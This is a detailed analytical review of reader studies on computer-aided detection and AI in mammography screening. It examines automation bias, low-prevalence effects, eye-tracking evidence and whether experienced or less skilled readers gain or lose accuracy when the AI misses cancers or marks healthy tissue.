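The figures for misplaced boxes probably understate how often participants overlooked the cancer. An answer counted as correct if the participant reported a mass, even if she had mistaken healthy tissue inside the box for one. In Experiment 4, participants reported a mass on almost half of the boxed images that didn't contain one, so they probably also mistook healthy tissue for a mass on some of the images that did contain one.

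When participants in Experiment 4 reported a mass on an image with a cancer, they correctly called it cancerous 74% of the time if there was no box, but only 60% if the box was elsewhere. Kunar and colleagues, who found this puzzling, suggest that participants assumed any mass outside the box was benign. That assumption should have made them better at classifying benign masses outside the box, but they were slightly worse (69.5%, compared with 73.6% when there was no box). Some participants may instead have mistaken healthy tissue in the box for a mass and had to guess whether it was cancerous, which would lower accuracy for both kinds of mass.

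### Whether participants did worse with CAD than without it

Experiments 1 and 3 provide the only comparison with working without CAD, but they had different participants. Differences between the groups could therefore reflect the people as well as the prompts, so these experiments don't provide a strict unaided baseline.

CAD brought no overall benefit for one rare cancer. Participants missed about two of the 20 cancers in every 1,000 images both with and without CAD, but they raised about 21 false alarms with it and 2 without it. Most of the harm came from cancers that CAD did not mark with a box. Participants missed 25.8% of these, compared with 10.2% of cancers without CAD in Experiment 1, a statistically significant difference. This is the best evidence in the five experiments that people do worse with CAD than without it on cases that it fails to mark. But participants in Experiment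 2 judged more than 5,000 images over several sessions, while those in Experiment 1 judged 1,000 at low prevalence in a single block, so boredom may have caused some of the extra misses.

With eight masses at low prevalence, by contrast, participants with CAD missed half as many cancers as those without it (9.9% against 20%), but their false alarm rate was almost three times as high. Per 1,000 images, they found two more cancers and raised about 220 more false alarms. Kunar and colleagues conclude that people miss more cancers with a misplaced or missing box than they do without CAD. In this condition, however, participants missed fewer cancers on images without a box (16.3%) than Experiment 3's participants missed without CAD (20%). They also reported a mass on 32% of the mass-free images without a box, so they may simply have been more willing to report a mass.

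The boxes probably didn't cause all of the extra false alarms. Experiment 5 repeated the high-prevalence part of Experiment 4 with new participants and the same proportions of correct and wrong boxes, and false alarms on boxed images fell from 45.6% to 11.3%. Experiment 5's participants raised fewer false alarms than people working without CAD in Experiment 3 and missed about as many cancers, but missed more benign masses (about 6% against 2.7%). Either the groups in Experiments 4 and 5 happened to be very different or the 5,000 low-prevalence images had changed how Experiment 4's participants judged. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people who get no feedback widen their definition of a category as examples become rarer. Something similar may have happened here, although they note that this tendency hasn't reliably appeared in visual search.

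A later experiment, reported in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (Kunar, Montana and Watson, 2024), included a control group that didn't use CAD. The 645 participants, recruited online, each viewed 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained a cancer. Six groups used CAD that correctly marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the six missed significantly more or fewer cancers than the control group. Only the groups with the most accurate CAD were better than the control group at telling cancers from normal images. With 44 people in the control group and 12 cancers each, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also compared misses over all 12 cancers, so fewer misses among the cancers that CAD marked correctly may have hidden more misses among the rest.

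The prompts did not consistently change the low-prevalence effect. In the one-cancer task, the miss rate rose by about ten percentage points when cancers became rare, with or without CAD. CAD mainly changed which cancers participants missed. The miss rate rose by 5.5 points for cancers with a correct box and by 24 points for cancers with no box.

In the eight-mass task, the prevalence effect disappeared with CAD. Kunar and colleagues attribute this to an unexpectedly high miss rate at high prevalence. Their explanation holds for cancers with a misplaced or missing box, but most cancers had a correct box. Across all cancers, the miss rate at high prevalence was about the same with CAD as without it (8.9% against 8.5%). The main change was at low prevalence, where the miss rate fell from 20% without CAD to 9.9% with it. Given the number of false alarms, this fall isn't evidence that participants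 had become better at finding rare cancers.

### Two explanations of a missed unmarked target

The explanations for the low-prevalence effect also apply to targets that CAD fails to mark. People may search less of the image or demand more evidence before reporting an unmarked target. Eye tracking can help separate these explanations, because someone who missed a target by searching less may never have looked at it, while someone who demanded more evidence must have looked at it.

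In *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?* (2012), Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe tracked the eyes of 47 untrained observers as they looked for a letter T among Ls in visual noise, a random texture that makes shapes harder to see. A simulated CAD marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. According to AuntMinnie's *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, observers searched less of the image with CAD than without it and spent much more of their time on the marked areas. Drew said that the benefit for marked targets and the harm for unmarked ones roughly cancelled out.

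This supports the first explanation but doesn't exclude the second. People who searched less of the image would have missed some targets because they never looked at them, but they may also have looked at other unmarked targets and dismissed them. Measuring how much each process contributed would require data on how often people had looked directly at the targets they missed. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) also links cues to ending a search too soon.

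The experiments by Kunar and colleagues didn't track eye movements, but their error rates provide some indirect evidence about whether people search less or require stronger signs of cancer before reporting it. Either change should make them miss more cancers, but only requiring stronger signs should also reduce false alarms on the tissue they do look at.

Experiment 5 fits the second pattern. On images without a box, participants missed more cancers than people in Experiment 3 did without CAD (14.6% against 8.5%) but raised fewer false alarms (6.9% against 10.8%). Calculated from these averages, d′ was almost the same (2.5 against 2.6), but the criterion was higher (about 0.2 against −0.1). Participants took at least as long to pass a normal image without a box as people in Experiment 3 did without CAD. They seem to have searched for as long as that group but demanded more evidence before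 reporting a cancer.

Experiment 2 fits the first pattern better. At low prevalence, participants missed more cancers on images without a box than people in Experiment 1 did without CAD, and they raised more false alarms. They passed normal images without a box in 0.67 seconds on average, compared with 0.93 in Experiment 1, though greater practice could explain part of this difference. The groups were small, so these comparisons are only suggestive, but they give some reason to think that each explanation is right in some conditions.

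### How far the results apply to clinicians

Kunar and colleagues say that the ideal experiment would have enough radiologists search for enough known cancers at low prevalence. But some CAD studies had only two or three readers, and Experiment 2 needed 5,000 images per person to include 100 cancers at 2% prevalence. Researchers can add test cases to real screening, but ethically they can add only a limited number and cannot make changes that might interfere with patients' care. Laboratory work avoids these problems and lets researchers control which cancers the CAD marks.

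The low-prevalence effect also seems to affect experts. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), experts and novices tried to identify abnormal white blood cells. When they got feedback after every answer, both groups became more reluctant to report abnormal cells when these were rare, though the effect was smaller in experts. Without feedback, prevalence had little or no effect on either group. Radiologists don't get immediate feedback during screening, but they know that cancer is rare, which can have a similar influence.

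Experts may respond to prompts differently from novices. Kunar and colleagues acknowledge that training may protect clinicians from being misled by wrong prompts. They also point out that real cancers vary much more than the few in their study, and that some CAD systems show prompts only on request.

The images may also exaggerate how much it matters that people search less. Because every mass was clear once a person looked straight at it, participants had fewer chances than radiologists do to look at a cancer and misjudge it. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites an estimate that 24% to 36% of missed cancers in mammography are missed because the radiologist didn't search the area containing them. If that is right, radiologists make most of their misses after looking in the right area, so a prompt that changes how they interpret a finding could matter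 more than one that changes where they look. Eye tracking of screening professionals tests this more directly.

Participants also had nothing at stake. Kunar and colleagues suggest that relying on the computer prompt may be an easy way to save effort when errors have minimal consequences, and that people might behave differently in a clinic. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* suggests that motivation matters. But motivation can't fully protect against errors, because the radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues missed more cancers when they believed they were reading for real patients than when they knew they were in an experiment.

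For direct evidence about clinicians, Kunar and colleagues point to a 2004 study by Zheng and colleagues. Radiologists in that study were more likely to miss masses in areas that CAD hadn't marked. Kunar and colleagues call this only a hint, because the study had few readers and 45 of its 110 images contained a mass.

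## When the AI misses a cancer or marks normal tissue

Stronger evidence about clinicians comes from studies that measured how practising screening readers performed on the same mammograms with and without computer support.

### Cancers that CAD left unmarked

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues wanted to estimate how often readers miss a cancer that CAD has also missed. The British trial with 50 readers gave them too few examples, because CAD had failed on only about 16 of its cancers. They put together 60 new cases, 30 of them cancers. CAD had correctly marked 10 of the cancers, marked only the wrong place on 11 and put no marks on 9. Twenty readers from the trial judged the set with CAD. Twelve were radiologists, and most of the others were radiographers (staff who take the images)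 trained to read them. The researchers didn't tell the readers that CAD would miss far more cancers than it had in the trial.

These readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. Earlier, they and the trial's other readers had recalled 76% when using CAD. The new cases might have been harder, so the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge them without CAD.

**Share of women recalled**

| Cases | With CAD (20 readers) | Without CAD (19 other readers) |
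|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked (9) | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, marked (12) | 8% | 13% |
| No cancer, unmarked (18) | 6% | 12% |

The cases were hard. Six senior readers looked at the cancers again, knowing where each one was, and the researchers concluded from their answers that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram. With those six excluded, readers recalled 33% of the women with unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it. For cancers marked in the wrong place, they recalled 55% with CAD and 67% without it. Both differences were statistically significant.

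But the readers with CAD recalled fewer women of every kind, including healthy women and women whose cancers CAD had marked correctly. A correct mark seems unlikely to make a reader miss a cancer, so the two groups probably differed in their general willingness to recall. The researchers couldn't assign readers at random because they only planned the second group after seeing the first group's results.

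A rough signal detection calculation from the averages suggests that the readers with CAD were stricter by about 0.3 to 0.4 units on four of the five kinds of case, and by 0.7 on unmarked cancers. A general difference of 0.35 would lower the recall rate for unmarked cancers from 46% to about 33%, which is half of the observed drop. With the invisible cancers excluded, it would account for about two-thirds of the drop. Using CAD may have caused this general strictness, but a difference between the two groups of people could explain it just as well.

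Comparing the same readers with and without computer-aided detection (CAD) avoids this problem. Alberdi and colleagues' handbook chapter describes a 2006 study by Taplin and colleagues in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms both ways. With CAD, they found more of the visible cancers that it marked but fewer of those it didn't mark.

The chapter also describes a further analysis of the original trial, using 5,839 reports that the 50 experienced readers had written on women with cancer. When they used CAD, readers were less likely to notice a cancer that it hadn't prompted, or to judge it malignant. The trial had randomised whether each reader worked with or without CAD first, so a general change between the first and second readings can't explain this. In the same reports, false prompts made readers more likely to judge harmless tissue to be cancer.

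### Ten screening readers with a current system

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied the same problem with deep-learning AI. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI, then again with it six weeks later. The researchers chose cases on which a commercial system often failed. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false prompts on the mammograms of 14 of the 20 healthy women.

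| Cases the AI got wrong (medians) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers (14): share that readers found | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy women with false prompts (14): share that readers recalled | 79% | 61% |

Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 10 without AI support and only five or six with it. The same people judged the same cases both times, unlike in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, so the difference can be described as a fall in performance.

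False prompts appeared to do no harm. Among women whose mammograms the AI had wrongly marked, readers recalled fewer with AI than without it, so their specificity on these cases rose from 21% to 39%. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes this as well-calibrated scepticism towards the AI's prompts, but there are two reasons to doubt that.

Many of the false prompts may have reassured readers. The system displayed a prompt wherever its suspicion score was 10 or more out of 100. AuntMinnie reproduces one healthy woman's mammogram with three prompts, two scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, who used the same company's software, counted an examination as flagged only if it scored at least 40, and by that standard the AI correctly left this woman's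 examination unflagged. If the readers could see the scores, a low number may have persuaded some of them to pass a woman they would otherwise have recalled, which would mean they were following the AI's advice rather than resisting it.

Everyone also read without AI first, so readers could have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round. That would explain why they found fewer cancers and recalled fewer healthy women. But it can't easily explain why recalls fell much more for the cancers the AI missed than for the healthy women it falsely marked. Even without AI, the readers recalled a slightly larger share of those healthy women than they found of those cancers, and with AI that gap roughly tripled.

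One explanation that fits these numbers is that the AI pulled readers towards its own answers while something else made them less willing to recall patients overall. In that case, the false prompts did cause some needless recalls, but the general reluctance to recall hid them. A control group that read the cases twice without AI would help to settle this. The readers' results on the 26 correctly marked cancers would also help, since a general reluctance to recall should lower their sensitivity there, while the AI's prompts should raise it.

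Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.47 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second without AI and 0.44 with it. On healthy women with false prompts, the average fixation lasted 0.56 seconds without AI and 0.54 with it. Fixations didn't change on cases the AI got right. Press accounts misreport the fixation lengths. AuntMinnie attributes them to the missed cancers, and Hall gives them as 54 and 56 seconds.

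According to Hall, Taib and colleagues conclude that readers overlooked cancers because they searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area. The data fit that explanation, but readers made only about one fixation fewer out of 14 over a 30-second reading, while they missed almost half of the cancers they had found alone. They probably also looked at some of these cancers and dismissed them because the AI hadn't marked them. Alberdi and colleagues cite observations of readers doing this at work, treating the absence of a prompt as evidence against recall.

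The case set was also very different from screening. Two-thirds of the women had cancer. Leaving aside any misplaced prompts, cancer was about as common among the cases without a prompt (14 of 20) as among those with one (26 of 40), so the prompts were useless as a guide to whether a woman had cancer. In the earlier screening example, only about one in 500 of the women the AI didn't flag had cancer. A reader who is less careful when there is no prompt will therefore make many errors in this experiment but very few per thousand women in a clinic.

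The low-prevalence effect might also cause readers in a clinic to find fewer cancers without AI. If they would find fewer than 71% of these cancers alone in ordinary screening, there are fewer correct decisions that the AI could turn into errors.

The readers had little practice with AI. With more practice, they might learn which cancers the system tends to miss, or come to trust it more. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist who wrote an editorial on the study, worries about the second possibility. She suggests that even experienced radiologists who are used to an AI performing well might not notice if a software update made it worse.

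### Findings that readers gave up

The study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues shows which decisions experienced readers changed when they had AI. With AI, they found 23 fewer cancers and recalled 71 fewer healthy women. The table shows how the individual readings changed before the radiologists discussed the cases. Two radiologists shared the role of reader one, and a third was reader two throughout.

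| Change from the first reading to the second | Reader one | Reader two |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged without AI | 321 | 251 |
| Of these, passed with AI | 66 (21%) | 102 (41%) |
| – healthy women, so the change was right | 41 | 70 |
| – women with cancer, so the change was wrong | 25 | 32 |
| Passed without AI, flagged with AI | 2 | 4 |
| – healthy women, so the change was wrong | 1 | 0 |

Readers almost never added a finding because of the AI, but they withdrew 168. About a third of those withdrawals were wrong. The proportion would be far lower in ordinary screening, where nearly all flagged women are healthy. Random variation between two readings can't explain why withdrawals so outnumbered additions, because it would produce changes in both directions. A general tendency to flag less on the second reading could contribute, since these readers also worked without AI first.

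Almost all the wrong withdrawals (54 of 57) were of findings that the reader had graded 3 on the study's five-point scale, which resembled BI-RADS. Reader one withdrew 30% of such findings and reader two withdrew 48%. But they withdrew only 7 of the 156 findings graded 4 or 5, so a missing AI mark rarely changed a reader's mind when she was fairly sure that she was looking at a cancer.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also say that wrong withdrawals were more common for subtle signs of cancer, such as distorted tissue or asymmetry between the breasts, than for calcifications, but their figures don't clearly show this. Readers withdrew distortions and asymmetries more often, but they were usually right to. Wrong withdrawals made up about 5% of flagged examinations with distortion and 2% of those with asymmetry, compared with about 6% for both calcifications and masses. Readers seldom withdrew calcifications,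 but in 12 of the 17 cases where they did, the woman had cancer.

Not every wrong withdrawal led to a missed diagnosis, because the other reader could still flag the examination. After the discussions, the radiologists using AI missed 39 cancers that they had recalled without it and recalled 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. Most of the net loss was in invasive cancers of 15 mm or less, but nine of the 23 had spread to the lymph nodes.

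Only one of these radiologists' changes turned a correct pass into a false alarm, but they had few opportunities to make that mistake, so this doesn't show that they were good at resisting false prompts. At the threshold of 40, the AI missed 118 cancers and flagged only 15 healthy women. The readers had also flagged about a third of the healthy women before they saw any AI output, so they may already have flagged some of those 15.

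The study is also poor evidence about the effect of experience, because the paper is inconsistent about which reader had more. Reader two withdrew findings about twice as often as reader one. According to the methods, reader two had more than five years in breast imaging and the others had more than ten, but a note to the results describes reader two as the more experienced.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the first, the AI moves readers towards its own balance between misses and false alarms, so one kind of error rises as the other falls. In the second, readers make more errors of any kind because they follow the AI when it is wrong. They argue that a screening programme could use the first form deliberately, for example to make strict and lenient readers more alike.

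Their overall results look mostly like the first form, because the readers' sensitivity and specificity both moved towards the AI's when they used it. But the distinction doesn't matter much for a woman whose cancer the AI missed, since the reader had flagged her examination and then passed it.

### More accurate reading with a narrower search

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) found that AI improved experienced readers' accuracy. Twelve breast screening radiologists, with a median of 12 years' experience, judged 150 examinations with and without AI while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Half of the women had cancer.

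| Measure | Without AI | With AI | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | < .001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | .06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | .46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | .33 |
| Share of the breast that fixations covered | 11.1% | 9.5% | .004 |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | .006 |
| Time before first looking at the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | .13 |

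The area under the curve was clearly higher with AI, meaning readers were more likely to rate a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case. Sensitivity and specificity were also higher, but those differences could be due to chance.

The radiologists spent an extra second on the lesion and looked at less of the rest of the breast. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search. Gommers said in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that low scores probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move quickly through normal cases, while high scores made them look again.

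This is compatible with what Taib and colleagues found. If readers focus on the places the AI marks, they will look longer at the cancers it marks and less carefully at the ones it misses. Gommers and colleagues averaged over all 75 cancers, so their results depend on how many the AI marked correctly. Taib and colleagues reported the cancers the AI missed separately and made sure to include many of them.

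The same behaviour can therefore raise or lower average sensitivity, depending on how many cancers the AI misses. In the study by Taib and colleagues, AI support lowered readers' sensitivity by 32 percentage points on the cancers the AI missed. Suppose, for illustration, that it raises sensitivity by 10 points on the cancers it marks. If the AI misses 10% of cancers, readers gain about 6 points overall. If it misses 35%, as it did in that study's case set, they lose about 5. Average sensitivity can therefore improve even when it falls sharply on the cancers the AI misses.

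RSNA reports that Gommers acknowledged the risk that over-reliance on AI could cause missed cancers and needless recalls. She considered wrong outputs relatively rare, because several studies have found AI as accurate as radiologists. That is a good reason to expect a benefit on average, but it is less reassuring about the cancers the AI misses, because a reader who looks at less of the breast is less likely to find them. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that the researchers raised automation bias as a possible concern for this reason.

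Marks may not always narrow the search. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study with chest X-rays, found that when the image had marks, radiologists took longer and looked at more of the lungs, but also reached the lesion sooner and spent longer on it. Some of the difference may come from how and when the software shows its marks.

### Why experience may not protect equally against both errors

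Across these studies, experienced readers did clearly worse with computer support on cancers it had missed, but usually no worse, and sometimes better, on healthy women it had marked. Similarly, in the aneurysm study by Kim and colleagues, false marks swayed the inexperienced readers but not the very experienced ones.

When the AI marks normal tissue, an experienced reader can look at the marked spot and compare it with the many harmless findings she has seen. If the AI misses a cancer, though, she has no mark to check, so to find it she has to search the whole image as carefully as she would have without AI, and then trust a doubtful finding of her own even though the software marked nothing. AuntMinnie reports that readers in the study by Taib and colleagues took a median of 34 seconds over cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds over cases with none, so they evidently spent time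 on the prompts before dismissing them.

Readers may also fail to notice that the software is missing cancers. Ten of the 20 readers who used CAD in the 2004 experiment by Alberdi and colleagues answered a questionnaire afterwards. CAD had missed two-thirds of the cancers, roughly twice the proportion in the earlier trial, but four of the ten thought the proportion was the same. Five found the prompts more useful than before because fewer were distracting. Screening readers are in a similar position, since they see every false prompt immediately but may not learn of a missed cancer for years.

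The evidence that missing prompts mislead experienced readers is fairly strong and comes from both CAD and deep-learning systems, including a trial that randomised the order of reading. The evidence that experienced readers resist false prompts is weaker. Two deep-learning studies suggest it, but a general shift towards stricter reading could have hidden some harm, and the randomised trial found that false prompts made harmless tissue look more suspicious to readers. Dratsch and colleagues found an upward bias mainly among inexperienced radiologists, which gives some support to the idea that experienced readers are more resistant, but that bias came from suggested categories rather than prompts.

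None of these mammography studies compared experts with beginners on the cancers that the AI missed, so they can't show whether experience reduces the harm. Experience might increase the harm, because a skilled reader finds more cancers alone and so could miss more of them by relying on the AI. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) looked for such an effect in the British trial. They measured each reader's skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, both without CAD. On the 15 most difficult cancers, of which CAD had correctly prompted only four, the six most skilled readers' sensitivity was 14.5 percentage points lower with CAD (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). The other 44 readers gained 1.6 points on the 45 easier cancers.

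This result calls for caution because the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the data. The six readers' high scores without CAD may also have been partly luck, in which case they would have done worse on another reading even without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that luck mattered much, because readers' skill scores were only weakly related to their sensitivity. But the six found about 40% of the difficult cancers without CAD and about 26% with it, while the other readers found 29% without it. One would expect such a fall to roughly the other readers' level if luck had played a part. The researchers also found no significant effect when they looked only at cancers that CAD had prompted incorrectly.

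Alberdi and colleagues cite a parallel from outside medicine, a 2005 study of spelling and grammar software by Galletta and colleagues. In that study, errors that the software failed to flag hurt the performance of people with better verbal skills more than that of people with weaker ones.

Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should set their systems to miss as few cancers as possible, since readers may dismiss the extra false prompts, provided that the total number of prompts doesn't rise and slow readers down. That would be difficult, because a lower threshold normally produces more prompts. A lower threshold would also make an image without prompts less likely to contain a cancer. That would give readers more reason to trust such images, so they might be less likely to catch the cancers the AI still missed.

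## Studies in which less skilled readers do better with AI

In the British CAD trial, the less skilled readers did slightly better on the easier cancers when they used CAD. Several studies of newer AI have found larger average gains among less skilled readers. These studies are the main evidence against the claim that non-experts do worse with AI than without it.

### General radiologists in American screening

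McCabe and colleagues published the largest of these studies in *Radiology* in July 2026. It compared radiologists at five American practices before and after the practices introduced AI. An earlier conference abstract, *Multistage AI-driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance*, describes the design. From September 2021 to May 2022, 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists read about 369,000 screening mammograms with older CAD. From August to December 2022, they read about 208,000 with AI that drew boxes around suspicious areas and gave each a category of suspicion.

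The general radiologists found 3.76 cancers per 1,000 examinations before the change and 4.99 after it. The specialists' rate went from 4.47 to 4.76, a difference that could be due to chance. These rates are adjusted for differences in patients and in the radiologists' experience.

General radiologists also recalled more women with AI, 10.40% instead of 9.06%. Per 10,000 women, that is about 12 more cancers and 134 more recalls, or roughly ten needless recalls for each extra cancer. According to Hall, the share of recalled women who had cancer still rose, from 3.38% to 3.89%, so the radiologists weren't recalling more women indiscriminately. The adjusted figures aren't quite consistent, since 3.38% of 9.06% is 3.06 cancers per 1,000 rather than the reported 3.76, probably because the researchers adjusted each figure separately. The detection rate rises by about a third either way.

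Breast imaging experts may have found some of the extra cancers. If the AI flagged an examination as suspicious and the general radiologist didn't recall the woman, a "Safeguard Review" sent the images to an expert. Any cancer the expert caught this way would raise the detection rate even if the general radiologist read no better. The general radiologists also knew about the review, and McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced how many women the radiologists recalled.

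A before-and-after comparison can also reflect anything else that changed in 2022. The specialists' results are a partial check, because a large change in the patients should have raised the specialists' detection rate too. But a significant rise in one group and a non-significant rise in the other don't show that AI helped the first group more. The specialists read fewer examinations, so the estimate of their change is less precise.

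McCabe and colleagues had no data on missed cancers, including those that appear between screenings. The detection rate captures some of the harm from over-reliance, because it falls when a radiologist passes a cancer she would otherwise have recalled. Its rise is therefore evidence that the AI helped general radiologists find more cancers than it caused them to miss, but it isn't a measure of how many they missed. The Safeguard Review couldn't have recovered cancers that the AI failed to flag. The study also compared the AI with older CAD, so it has no baseline for radiologists reading unaided.

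McCabe works for DeepHealth, which sells the software. Axente (2026), in *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients*, an article on the company's website, says the data came from the same deployment as an earlier study called ASSURE. The two studies therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. Across all the radiologists, ASSURE found 5.6 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 4.6 without it, with recall rates of 11.1% and 10.6%, according to The ASCO Post's *Large AI Breast Cancer Screening Trial Increases Detection Rate*.

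A 2024 reader study tested DeepHealth's AI without a second review. Radiology Business reported that nine general radiologists and nine breast specialists read 240 tomosynthesis examinations, which combine X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional image. Their average area under the curve rose from 0.87 without AI to 0.93 with it. The general radiologists gained 0.08 and the specialists 0.04. The result makes it more likely that some of the general radiologists' gain in the clinic came from their own reading, but DeepHealth and its parent company ran this study too.

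### Readers who miss many cancers alone

*AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading*, a 2025 Italian study by Brancato, Magni and colleagues, grouped readers by how well they performed without AI. Twenty-six radiologists, four of them residents, judged 150 mammograms, 30 of which showed a cancer. They read them all without AI first, then with it at least 15 days later. The AI gave each breast a probability of cancer and marked the suspicious areas if that probability was 10% or more. The radiologists decided only whether to recall each woman.

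On average, sensitivity rose from 69.2% without AI to 84.5% with it, while specificity stayed about the same (90.8% and 91.8%). Sensitivity rose from 56.7% to 79.7% among the 13 readers with below-median sensitivity, and from 81.8% to 89.2% among the other 13.

Some of the difference between the two halves must be regression to the mean. Readers who were unlucky on the first reading are more likely to be in the lower half, and they would tend to score higher on a second reading even without AI. Lucky readers in the upper half would tend to score lower.

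The published figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. If a reader has a 69.2% chance of finding each of 30 cancers, luck alone gives her score a standard deviation of √(0.692 × 0.308 / 30), or 8.4 percentage points. The actual standard deviation between readers was 15.6 points, so luck would account for 8.4² / 15.6², or about 29%, of the variance. On a second reading, each half of the readers should then move about 29% of the way back towards the overall average. Both halves were about 12.5 points from that average, so the lower half would rise and the upper half would fall by about 4 points.

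After this correction, the lower half gained about 19 points from the second session instead of 23, and the upper half gained about 11 instead of 7. Regression to the mean explains about a sixth of the lower half's gain, but nearly half of the difference between the two groups' gains. The correction would be too large if some cancers are obvious to everyone and others to nobody, and too small if a reader's general willingness to recall changes from day to day.

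Another check is to group the readers by something other than their scores, because regression to the mean then shouldn't favour any group. Brancato and colleagues report sensitivity for several such groups. The last column below shows how much the number of missed cancers fell.

| Readers | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Gain (points) | Fall in misses (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
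| Fewer than 1,000 mammograms a year | 50.0% | 75.3% | 25.3 | 51% |
| 1,000 to 3,000 a year | 74.4% | 85.6% | 11.2 | 44% |
| More than 3,000 a year | 73.7% | 86.9% | 13.2 | 50% |
| Self-rated beginners | 60.7% | 79.6% | 18.9 | 48% |
| Self-rated average readers | 68.9% | 85.2% | 16.3 | 52% |
| Self-rated experts | 79.2% | 89.2% | 10.0 | 48% |
| Less than 6 years in breast imaging | 65.4% | 82.1% | 16.7 | 48% |
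| 6 to 10 years | 82.2% | 87.8% | 5.6 | 31% |
| More than 10 years | 70.3% | 86.7% | 16.4 | 55% |

The less practised readers still gained most, so regression to the mean can't be the whole explanation. Years of experience made little difference, as readers with less than 6 years gained about as much as those with more than 10. Some groups are very small. Only three readers had 6 to 10 years' experience and, judging from the averages, only about five read fewer than 1,000 mammograms a year.

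Misses fell by about half in nearly every group, and also in the lower and upper halves after the correction for regression to the mean. The AI may therefore have reduced misses by about the same proportion for all of these readers, with the weaker readers gaining more points because they had more misses to avoid.

The study can't show that the AI caused the whole improvement. Nobody read the cases twice without AI, so practice or memory could account for part of it. However, if readers had only become more willing to recall patients, specificity would have fallen, and it didn't.

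With the AI's help, the less sensitive readers found 79.7% of the cancers, while the AI alone found 83.3%. They must therefore have missed some cancers that the AI had marked.

### Residents and trainees

The evidence for residents is less consistent. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, Goh, Du and colleagues compared nine junior residents, four senior residents and four consultants in Singapore. The participants read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then, after a one-month break, with AI that showed a heatmap and risk scores.

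| Readers | Area under the curve without AI | Area under the curve with AI | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior residents | 0.84 | 0.86 | 56.9% | 61.6% |
| Senior residents | 0.85 | 0.88 | 55.4% | 64.1% |

Neither group's improvement in the area under the curve, the study's main measure, was statistically significant (P = .38 for juniors and .13 for seniors). The juniors' gain may be smaller than the figure in the table, because the paper's text gives it as 0.008. Both groups' sensitivity did rise significantly, with no loss of specificity. The consultants' sensitivity rose from 68.5% to 70.5%, which could be due to chance.

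The abstract's conclusion that AI "significantly improved diagnostic performance" among residents is therefore too strong, although nothing in the results suggests that AI made residents worse on average. Two of the researchers co-founded the company that makes the AI.

Goh and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean might explain why residents gained more than consultants. That is unlikely, because they grouped readers by training rather than by unaided score. A better explanation is that residents had more errors to correct, as in the Italian study.

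*A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain with a new AI called VersaMammo. Six radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 500 mammograms. At each level of experience, one radiologist read with AI first and the other read without it first, with a month between readings. This balances the effects of practice, which the Italian and Singaporean studies couldn't do.

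The researchers scored the readers by macro-F1, which gives every category equal weight. For each category, it combines the share of its cases that a reader identifies with how often she is right when she chooses that category.

| Readers | Macro-F1 without AI | Macro-F1 with AI | Seconds per case without AI | Seconds per case with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior, 1–5 years (2) | 36.5% | 52.5% | 60.7 | 32.6 |
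| Mid-level, 6–10 years (2) | 46.1% | 56.4% | 38.2 | 32.8 |
| Senior, over 10 years (2) | 51.1% | 55.0% | 52.2 | 24.1 |

The AI alone scored 52.9%, almost exactly what the junior radiologists scored with its help. It showed them a suggested category, so they could have reached that score by copying its suggestions. With AI, they also agreed with each other much more often and took about half as long, as one would expect if they were copying. This doesn't prove that they copied, but a large average gain is compatible with heavy reliance on the AI. The mid-level readers scored higher with AI than either they or the AI did alone, so they must have used some of their own judgement.

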